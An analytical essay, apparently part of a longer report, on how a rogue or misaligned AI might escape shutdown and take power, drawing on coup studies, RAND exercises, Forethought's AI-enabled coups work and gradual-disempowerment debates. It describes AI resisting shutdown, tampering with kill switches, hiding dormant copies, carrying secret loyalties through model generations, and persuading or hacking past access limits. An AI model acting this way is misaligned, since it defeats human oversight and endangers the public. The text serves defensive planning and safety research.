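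A power cut would probably be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to find the right building, and it is unclear who has the legal authority to order a shutdown. If the company did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to force it. Backup power adds to the delay. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own supplies after losing their grid connection.

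Americans for Responsible Innovation says that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, which leaves them vulnerable to a long blackout. But if officials cut the power to stop an AI, even short-term backup could give it enough time to send a copy of a trillion-parameter model elsewhere, which would take about 13 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier. Officials would therefore need to cut the data links before the power, or at the same time.

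*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes ways to build an emergency shutdown into each layer of the technology, and points to refineries and chemical plants, which have had such systems for years. Unlike a refinery, however, an AI might try to keep itself running. Gruetzemacher would partly address this by requiring the shutdown system to disconnect the AI by default if anything tampers with the system. An AI could then cause an expensive false shutdown, but it could not keep itself running just by breaking the switch.

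### After an AI has spread

Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an AI escapes, when it is capable but still depends on a few computers that people can identify. If defenders miss that period, they have to act against the wider infrastructure the AI relies on, starting with data centres and networks, then robots and factories, and finally the power supply. Each step does more damage to everyone else. Shutting down the power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

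Governments may not know when an AI loss of control incident has begun. In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, participants advised an imaginary president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind it. Hugging Face had that problem on a small scale in July, when it disclosed an attack without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

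In November 2025 RAND also published Vermeer's assessment of three extreme responses to an AI that has already spread around the world. It covers only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and all three have serious problems.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. But the damage is hard to predict, and reaching an AI everywhere would take many explosions because each affects only part of the globe. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The pulses would also wreck the electricity supply that people depend on, while the AI would need only a few working computers to keep running.

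**Shutting down the internet.** The internet consists of many separately run networks with no central switch, and 112.ua reports that it has so many alternative cables that a complete shutdown is close to impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI that depends on communication between its copies, though the AI would probably keep spreading. The shutdown would also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response.

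**Releasing another AI.** Vermeer considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", simpler programs that would multiply quickly and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, but is unsure whether they could compete with it. The hunter would probably need to be as unrestricted as the AI it was chasing, so its makers would be releasing a second system they might not be able to recall. Gruetzemacher thinks these tools would be more useful for clearing out an AI that other measures had already contained.

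Clearing out the AI could take a long time, because an AI that expected a shutdown might leave dormant copies on home devices, ready to restart when the networks came back. Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to keep the networks off indefinitely or replace the computers and network equipment altogether. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

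## Coups: which places must be held to take power

An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers would be hard to remove, but to govern, it would still have to get soldiers, officials and workers to obey it, or find machines to replace them. Officials wrote most of the lists in the earlier cases with disruption in mind, so those lists are little help in working out how an AI might do this.

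Coups are a better guide because, if a short list of assets gives control of a country, plotters have a strong reason to find it. Powell and Thyne, whose dataset currently runs to an attempt in Niger in August 2026, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other insiders to remove a country's leader. Plotters usually start with a small part of the army and have a few hours to take control of the state. About half of the attempts since 1950 have succeeded.

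### What plotters hold and what they only disable

Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, a book first published in 1968, treats a coup as a kind of military operation. Because the plotters have so few troops, he separates the targets they must hold from those they only need to put out of action until the rest of the state accepts them:

| Target | What the plotters do with it |
|---|---|
| Leaders who control the army, the police or a militia | Arrest them at once |
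| The broadcaster that people associate with the government | Seize it and hold it against a counter-attack |
| Other broadcasters | Disable them |
| Telephones and other communications | Disable as many as possible |
| Main roads and junctions in the capital | Hold a few strong positions |
| Airports and railways | Block them |
| Military and police headquarters, and one or two symbolic buildings | Occupy them, in some cases later |

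A cabinet and its close advisers can number 200 people, far too many to arrest in one night. Luttwak therefore looks for the few who could order someone to use force. They are quite different from the people a country needs most in normal times. A minister of economic planning, for example, may be indispensable to the government then but unable to stop a coup.

Plotters need only one station to make their own announcement, but they have to cut every other channel to stop the government from answering. In July 1918 the Left Socialist Revolutionaries rose against the Bolsheviks in Moscow and took the telegraph office, but not the telephone office. While they sent telegrams across Russia asking for support, Lenin telephoned for troops, who crushed the revolt.

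Some targets matter only for what they symbolize. In Ghana in 1966, plotters fought their way into Flagstaff House, the presidential residence, although the president was abroad and the building contained no important equipment. They wanted it because people in the capital associated it with power. An analyst listing what Ghana's government depended on would have had no reason to include it.

### Why officers change sides

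Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives a different explanation of why these targets matter. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) contrasts it with two older views. Luttwak treats a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins, while others treat it as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect to win.

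A small calculation shows how expectations can outweigh loyalty. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side, which may mean prison or death, at −4. The officer also prefers the government, and values backing it at an extra 2 whoever wins. If the officer thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, the expected values are:

- for joining the plotters, *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4;
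- for backing the government, (1 − *p*) − 4*p* + 2 = 3 − 5*p*.

For example, an officer who wants the government to survive might still join the plotters if the coup seems more than 70% likely to succeed, while an officer with no preference would join if it seems more than 50% likely. Each officer who joins makes success more likely, which may persuade others to join.

In a coup, broadcasting is more important than buildings. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters should announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but it can become true if enough commanders believe it. A national broadcast works better than private messages because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Governments can also use broadcasts to defeat coups, as the king of Spain did in 1981 when he appeared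 on television in military uniform to oppose one.

If Singh is right, some coups should need hardly any visible force. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* gives two examples. The Thai army used no tanks in its 2014 coup, and in Turkey's 2007 "e-coup" the army only posted a commentary on its website. But people took these armies seriously because they could have sent tanks.

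Singh compiled all 471 known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He sorted the leaders by rank into generals, majors to colonels, and captains and below. Attempts led by higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017:

| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
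|---|---|---|
| Officers who belonged to the political elite | 191 | 76.4% |
| Other officers | 286 | 29% |

Whether someone counts as an insider or an outsider in a coup depends on political position instead of rank. Colonel Nasser of Egypt therefore counts as an outsider in the 1952 coup but an insider in the 1954 coup, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta.

Singh thinks senior officers do better because they have the connections and authority to make a coup seem certain to succeed. Sutton (2016), reviewing the book in *Seizing Power*, objects that senior officers may do better because they command more troops. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act only when their chances seem worth the risk of hanging, so success rates partly reflect how much risk they will accept. Junior officers might do worse because they attempt coups at longer odds.

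The case studies are mixed too. The Soviet coup of August 1991 supports Singh. The plotters had the top officers on their side and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were unsure their troops would obey. But in Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the broadcasts and still failed because loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging in Ghana.

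Orbach describes how more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, with some generals inclined to support them. After the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down, nobody important could back it any longer. Expectations strongly affect whether a coup succeeds, but they depend partly on whom soldiers already think they should obey.

### Turkey in July 2016

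On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. They blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, bombed the parliament and took over the state broadcaster, TRT, where they had a newsreader read out their statement.

The plotters had seized TRT, the station that both Luttwak and Singh would have told them to seize. According to Middle East Transparent's *Military coup attempt failed to control information*, this kept Erdoğan off that channel, but within hours he appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, by mobile phone video call and urged people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Soldiers reached CNN Türk only after he had spoken, and both channels were back on air by dawn.

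The Strategy Bridge counts CNN Türk among the outlets the plotters captured and treats their failure as evidence against Singh. But the channel's broadcasts had already hurt the coup by the time the plotters captured the station, which weakens that argument. Singh criticised them for leaving it on air. He also thought their statement lacked credibility because it was anonymous and no general had appeared on screen to stake his life on the coup's success.

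A CNN Türk journalist writing in Informed Comment (2017) says that staff resisted the soldiers with help from the police, and that opponents of the coup organised through Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is somewhat dated, as is his view that street protests don't matter. Singh was less sure about social media because, he said, Twitter spreads information well but privately, so people can't tell what everyone else has seen.

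By 2016, the state broadcaster was no longer a chokepoint. When a country had one station, whoever held the building decided what everyone heard. But countries had many stations long before smartphones (even Haiti had 18 radio stations in 1967), so Luttwak advised plotters to hold one and disable the rest. By then, the rest included private television channels and millions of phones. In his preface to the 2016 edition, written before the Turkish coup, Luttwak warns that plotters can't expect to gain much from seizing "the radio station". The coup supports that warning over his main text, which still calls control of official mass media the plotters' most important weapon.

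Telling the whole country at once who was in charge mattered as much as ever, but it no longer required a particular building. This helped the government, which needed only one channel that the plotters had missed. It would help less against an AI trying to spread a false announcement, because the AI would have more channels to choose from. The government could reply, provided people could tell its real messages from fakes.

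The phone call may not have decided the outcome. CDA Institute's *Vimy Paper 37* (2022) gives most weight to the fact that the plotters had to start six hours early after Turkish intelligence detected them. DW's *Coup failure* suggests the night might have gone quite differently if the team sent to get Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes sooner. Luttwak's advice to arrest the leader who coordinates the security forces has held up better than his advice about broadcasting.

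### Replacing the people a coup needs

Luttwak and Singh both assume that plotters need other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if they didn't. Even dictators now depend on many people who can refuse to help, and AI could replace most of them:

- Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots and autonomous weapons might obey one person.
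- Civil servants can resign or obstruct. AI systems could run surveillance, censorship and propaganda without them.
- Workers can strike. If AI does their jobs, a strike no longer puts pressure on the government.
- Engineers at an AI company can refuse an order or report it. AI researchers could do the work without anyone outside the leadership knowing.

In such a world, the decisive assets would be the AI systems that control weapons and those that build later AI systems. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive might use control of the systems that build AI to gain control of those that run weapons. The executive replaces staff with AI systems that follow orders and has them make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, until an army buys one of these systems to run its robots. The robots pass the army's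 tests and later turn on the government.

The plotters might not need the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Under Singh's theory, those forces might stay out because they would not want to join a fight they expected to lose.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this would require far more capable AI than existed then, and it wants safeguards in place before such systems arrive. AI companies should train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They should also check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and have security strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering. Several independent groups should have access to the most capable models, so that no small group has them to itself. Governments should make sure no one person can direct enough military AI to stage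 a coup.

A leader who wanted power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but argues that no single person could remove all of them, and that many leaders would never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

### Dividing military command

Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Rulers who fear coups have long done something similar with people. Luttwak says the most important precaution is to keep separate armed forces, so that none has a monopoly of force. Syria under Bashar al-Assad had five competing spy services, partly because an agent who discovers a plot is well placed to join it. With several services, an agent who joins can't be sure that the other plotters aren't spies for a rival service.

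South Korea shows the danger of merging security services. In 1977, under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean raids, it merged the security units of its army, navy and air force. Two years later an assassin killed the president, and the general in charge of the merged command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take power. Luttwak thinks this could not have happened with three competing organisations. The merger was a sensible defence against North Korea, but it also created a chokepoint that an insider could exploit.

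Suppose an army relies on robots, and each supplier's AI model has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the whole force has a 5% chance of being disloyal. With four equal suppliers whose risks are independent, the chance that at least a quarter of the force is disloyal rises to about 19%, but the chance that half or more is disloyal falls to 1.4%. Dividing the force helps if the loyal part can and will stop the rest. It helps much less if the suppliers all built on the same model, or if one quarter could take power before the others reacted.

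Nuclear weapons need a different kind of division, because four separate commands that could each launch a missile would give an intruder four chances. Command is safer if several people must agree to a launch, since an intruder then has to deceive or control all of them. But requiring many approvals also makes a launch easier to block, which matters to a government that relies on the threat of retaliation.

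Division has drawbacks for conventional forces too. Rulers who fear coups discourage their forces from talking to one another, and Luttwak blames this for many Arab military defeats. Duplicate forces are also expensive. A government that buys military AI would face the same trade-off, since systems from different suppliers may work together less well than systems from a single supplier.

### A misaligned AI acting for itself

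Forethought writes mainly about people who use AI to seize power, though it mentions that plotters might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI, succeed for a while, and then lose power to it. Much of its argument also applies to an AI acting on its own behalf. An army that couldn't detect a model's secret loyalty to an executive would probably have as much trouble detecting the model's own hidden aims. Such loyalties and aims might pass from one generation of models to the next in the same way, and the same audits could reveal either.

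Other safeguards carry over less well. Training a model to obey the law doesn't help if the training fails, and failed training is how a model becomes misaligned. Limits on how much military AI one person can direct don't apply to a model acting on its own. Buying models from several suppliers still helps, unless those models share the same hidden aims or learn to cooperate.

A general who leads a coup can declare himself president, and officers know what it means to obey him. An AI would also lack this advantage, and would probably need people to give orders in its name or without knowing whose orders they were. Luttwak describes how Salah Jadid took power in Syria in 1966 but could not rule openly, because most Syrians would not have accepted a ruler from his minority. Jadid appointed a president, a prime minister and a full cabinet, but made the major decisions himself. An AI that worked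 through a human figurehead would not have to occupy any of the buildings on Luttwak's list.

Coup plotters use broadcasts to win over officers, but thousands of copies of an AI model might not need one if they already shared the same aim. Copies don't always act together, though, as the badly coordinated break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

RAND's rogue AI exercise gave the defenders' problem to people who might have to deal with it. They played members of the National Security Council advising an imaginary president. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

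At the start, someone has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents are behind it. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

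Players knew they should disconnect or defend the most vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't have a good idea of what that was. So they started with the government's official list of critical infrastructure sectors and asked for more detail.

The players' choices also depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't both confront China and work with it. An AI that could make its attack look like China's might set its opponents against each other without taking anything on their lists.

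Players did find some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including hardening critical infrastructure and military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. In one session, players pointed out that an AI which had spread this far had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications. Officials would therefore need another secure way to talk, unlike Lenin, who had a working telephone, and Erdoğan, who had a working mobile network.

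The exercise shows that experienced people, with two hours to think, had no better list available than one made for other purposes. It is not evidence that an AI could do what the scenario describes, because RAND wrote the AI's success into it. It also didn't test whether the players' preferred defences would work.

### RAND's extinction study

Another RAND team set a much harder goal for the AI and asked whether it could achieve it. Vermeer, who led the team, describes its work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining three routes:

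- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
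- **Climate.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough. Industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, however, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave the planet uninhabitable if nobody noticed and stopped the production.

The team found two routes it could not rule out, both immensely difficult. To succeed on either, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the people who supported it were gone.

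This is somewhat reassuring about extinction but much less so about a takeover, because an AI that wanted to rule people would not have to kill them all or manage without them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study starts with extinction, when an AI would gain control first and could then take as long as it liked to do anything else. If so, the main question is how it would gain control, which the study did not set out to answer.

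The difference also affects which nuclear systems to guard. An AI that could launch a few missiles could not come close to causing extinction, but it could threaten cities to force a government to give in. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures, like screening DNA orders, would be useful even if no AI ever tried to do such things.

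### Which assets the accounts share

Two kinds of asset appear in all five accounts:

| Account | Control of force | Influence over people |
|---|---|---|
| Coup as a military operation | Ministers and headquarters that command troops and police | The official broadcaster, with other channels disabled |
| Coup as coordination | Officers' willingness to bring their units over | A public claim to have won |
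| AI-enabled coup | Military AI, and the systems that build it | AI for persuasion and propaganda |
| Robot insurgency exercise | Military command and communications, and robots | Secure communications and messages to the public |
| Extinction study | Systems that launch nuclear weapons | The ability to persuade people to help |

Military and nuclear command is the asset best suited to guarding. Governments know where it is and already protect it, and few attempts to take and keep power could succeed against an army that remained loyal and able to fight. Influence over people is just as important but much harder to guard, because it no longer depends on one building. It can depend on a general's reputation, a voice on the phone or a rumour that the other side has already lost.

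Other assets appear in only some accounts. AI developers are central to Forethought's argument but were not on the list the RAND players used. Water and power systems matter a great deal in the exercise, but none of the plotters in Luttwak's examples had to capture a waterworks.

None of the accounts includes the kind of obscure system that intruders relied on in the earlier cases, such as an old back door on a web server, a technician's reusable login or a cloud customer's test application. Coup plotters can ignore these because they start inside the state, with ranks, uniforms and soldiers used to obeying them. An AI would have to break in from outside, unless someone had already given it a position of trust.

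## Critical functions handed to AI: power gained without an attack

Coup plotters start from positions the state has already given them, and an AI could gain such a position lawfully. A grid company, a bank or an army might install it to do one job, then give it more work because it did the first job well. Defences against intruders wouldn't stop this, because the organisation itself would have given the AI access to the function they protect.

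### Advice, supervised action and unsupervised action

How much power an AI gains this way depends partly on what its owner lets it do:

| Level of authority | At a grid operator | At a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecasts tomorrow's demand | Flags a suspicious payment |
| Supervised action | Drafts a switching order, which a person approves | Proposes freezing an account, which a person confirms |
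| Unsupervised action | Opens a circuit breaker itself | Freezes the account itself |

Some machines have long acted without human approval. Protective relays, for example, disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second. A relay follows a rule that engineers can test in advance, but a general-purpose AI may choose its own response to a situation that nobody tested.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

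Most reported uses of AI in the energy industry are advisory, but an AI can be essential without being in command. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. The Texas grid operator is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on using machine learning to plan new grid connections, Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*. The US Department of Energy wants to go further and is funding tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

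AI's authority varies more in other sectors. It advises doctors on diagnoses and raises fraud alerts at banks. Driverless taxis carry passengers, but only in areas their companies have chosen. According to the American Security Project, AI systems that work without human oversight, or that provide the main basis for federal decisions, are spreading rapidly in the American government and armed forces. Those two kinds of system belong at opposite ends of the table, but they may be hard to tell apart in practice if an official always follows the AI's advice.

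### When advice becomes control

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes nominal authority from effective control. In its example, a company that runs transmission lines buys an AI assistant to help with incidents, maintenance and operating decisions. The assistant reads manuals, incident records and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. The human operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it.

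The operator had the authority to refuse, but the attacker determined what happened. A misaligned assistant could do the same without a corrupted manual.

People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which researchers call automation bias. Speed makes this worse. If an assistant made 300 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, the operator would have less than two and a half minutes to review each, even with nothing else to do. At that pace, the operator might catch an absurd recommendation but would probably miss a plausible but wrong one.

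Managers may also not know how much authority they have given to AI. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Some employees use AI tools that their employers have never approved or recorded, a practice called shadow AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI cited a risk in "growing dependency".

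None of this shows how often AI advice already determines decisions. Thapa and colleagues caution that their review measures how much evidence exists on each problem, not how often the problem occurs.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI made a sudden grab for power. In outline:

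1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI will do more and more of that work better or more cheaply, and competition will push institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in government will reinforce one another.
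5. People could end up unable to regain their influence, although no single event took it from them.

Critics have challenged every step.

Even if institutions no longer need people's work, people's spending might be enough to keep institutions serving them. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) considers an economy in which no human produces anything but companies still make what people buy. Purchases then work like votes, and they reflect people's needs better if everyone has the same basic income. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that people would still own capital, could have AI invest it for them, and could put a tax of more than 50% on any wages AI systems earned.

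The authors reply that all of these incomes depend on the state to protect property and collect taxes. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments can't. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that taxes AI instead of workers to one that relies on oil revenue and has less reason to look after its citizens. It proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The argument is better supported by the fact that some oil states provide generously for citizens who have little say in government.

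**Will competition force people to hand over control?** Davidson points out that competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because a business owner could let an AI run everything and still collect the profits. In reply, one of the paper's authors imagines two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people may no longer control it.

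The disadvantage of keeping human approval depends on how much it slows growth. If two equal companies compete and the one that keeps human approval grows 1% more slowly each month, after ten years it would have about 23% of their combined business. That is a serious loss, but it leaves plenty of time to pass a law that binds both companies. Critics also ask why only the stronger team should survive. Many grid operators have no competitor in their own region, so they should find it easier to keep people in charge than traders or armies do.

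Davidson accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he expects the leaders of governments and AI companies to keep their power, especially if truthful AI advisers warn them of the danger. That would leave a few people with far too much power, as in an AI-enabled coup, but it would not disempower everyone.

The authors respond that leaders often serve the institutions they nominally control, and that formal power can become empty. British officials, for example, still do many things in the king's name. A critic notes that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of more, rather than through a gradual, peaceful shift.

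*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet this definition. A utility that relies on AI to forecast demand still has control if it can replace the model or return to its old method.

**Would the losses reinforce one another?** Davidson argues that if people kept most of the money, their spending would still shape culture, even if AI produced nearly all of that culture. The authors reply that culture also shapes what people want to buy. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can already influence the very rich. Davidson counters that the same connections could preserve human influence, since people begin with most of it. The paper shows how a decline in human influence could reinforce itself, but not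 that such a decline must start.

**Would people let it happen?** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who saw their influence disappearing might strike, organise or vote for restrictions. Davidson also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. One of the authors replies that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Jedlička's alternative also includes serious social conflict, perhaps before AI is capable of what people fear.

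Davidson's rough guess is that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems work for their owners, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson finds the argument for universal disempowerment much more persuasive if AI systems are misaligned. A leader can't rely on a misaligned AI adviser to warn of a takeover that would advance the adviser's goals.

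Gradual handover could therefore give a misaligned AI an unguarded route to power. The AI would not need to break into anything as long as people kept extending its authority and didn't notice how it was using that authority.

### Making money and persuading people

An AI could also gain influence by making money. It would use banks and markets as other customers do, so security staff would have no intrusion to detect. It would usually need a person or company to hold the money. Banks check their customers' identities, but a real person acting for an AI might pass, just as a scientist with a real job might pass a DNA company's checks.

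Legal changes could reduce an AI's need for a human front. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called an A-corp for companies run by AI and acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. It suggests redistributing some of the gains, particularly to people who lose their jobs, and leaves other kinds of disempowerment to political remedies.

Lawful growth would take time, even at extraordinary rates. An AI that started with $1 million and doubled it every year would need 20 years to reach $1 trillion. If governments taxed half of each year's gains, it would need about 34. But an AI might not need nearly that much, because it could rent computers, pay people to act for it or fund a political campaign with a much smaller sum.

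Early evidence of AI's ability to earn money was unimpressive. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because it sold some items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they could earn now. But it shows that an AI that can write good software may still be bad at business.

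Evidence on persuasion is stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. The participants were members of the public with little at stake. An official with colleagues, advisers and a reputation to protect may be harder to persuade, especially on a decision that others will examine.

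An AI might find it easier to influence an official who already relies on it for advice. If it could choose which options the official saw and which risks to leave out, it would not have to win an argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, treats deferring to an AI as harmful only when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. A minister can accept a sound forecast without losing anything, but if the forecast leaves out an inconvenient risk, the minister loses some control over the decision and may never find out.

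Protecting critical systems from intruders doesn't stop an AI from using money or persuasion to gain power. Neither method is certain to work, because governments can seize assets and officials can change their minds.

### Using the list to limit AI's authority

Officials can also use a list of critical functions to identify where AI should not act without supervision. The 55 National Critical Functions would be a starting point, though entries such as "Supply water" are too broad to use as they stand, because an AI that prints water bills needs fewer limits than one that sets the chlorine dose.

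Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, offer a way to make these distinctions. They argue that nobody yet agrees on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. So they concentrate on three things that the people installing an AI can decide:

- **Deployment context** is the job the AI does and the place where it does it. Scanning old documents for an army is much less dangerous than helping to choose targets for the same army.
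- **Affordances** are the resources and connections through which an AI can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the actions people have authorised it to take. An AI may be able to reach a social media site, for example, but have permission only to read it.

They treat critical infrastructure, military work and AI research as high-stakes. They also think some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits.

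A hypothetical regional grid operator wants to use AI in its control room. This is a high-stakes context because a bad command could cause failures elsewhere on the grid. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues take from the literature, AI systems that manage energy demand cause longer and longer blackouts, and some block people from intervening. Stix and colleagues estimate that such a crisis could cost about $2.26 trillion if 5–15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU went unmet for three months.

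The operator would then ask, for each job, which connections and permissions the AI really needs. It might decide as follows:

| Proposed job | Affordances | Permissions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Weather and past demand data | Send forecasts to staff | Allow, and compare with a simpler forecast |
| Plan switching for repairs | A copy of live grid data and a simulator | Draft orders | Allow, if a person checks and sends each order |
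| Operate circuit breakers | The control network | Send commands | Refuse |
| Manage staff logins | The login server | Change other people's access | Refuse |

The second job shows why affordances and permissions need separate attention. If the operator connects the AI to the control network and only forbids it to send commands, an AI that is good at hacking might get around the restriction. A one-way link that copies data out of the control network and carries nothing back is safer. Like the smaller chlorine pump at the waterworks, it makes the harmful action impossible instead of relying on the AI to follow a rule. The person who sends the orders still has to check them properly, because the AI can still give bad advice.

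In an emergency, a person may be too slow to prevent a cascade, so the grid needs automatic protection. This is the strongest argument for letting an AI act unsupervised, but the protection doesn't have to come from an AI, and relays already provide it for many faults. The operator could let an AI suggest new relay settings and have engineers test them before using them.

If the operator later let an AI send some low-risk commands itself, it would need to know how quickly staff could stop the AI. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the first unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people take to understand an alert and agree on what to do. If that takes ten minutes, an AI that can send one command a second could send 600 in that time, while one limited to a command every five minutes could send two or three. They call this approach bounded deployment,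 which also includes isolation, human approval and a way to undo changes.

### Whether the limits would last

Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to weaken such limits. An AI that can only advise is less useful than one that can act, and each year the AI performs well makes the restrictions seem harder to justify. They also warn that a more advanced AI might persuade people to give it more access, or find its own way around the limits. The operator could require someone who doesn't work with the AI to approve any increase in its authority, so that the AI would at least have to persuade a second person.

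They also argue that once a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control, most paths eventually lead to one, because nobody can guarantee that the AI will never malfunction. This is too strong, since many malfunctions would be small, and people could notice and correct them. But the argument gives a good reason to avoid that situation, because the operator could not know in advance which malfunction would be the serious one.

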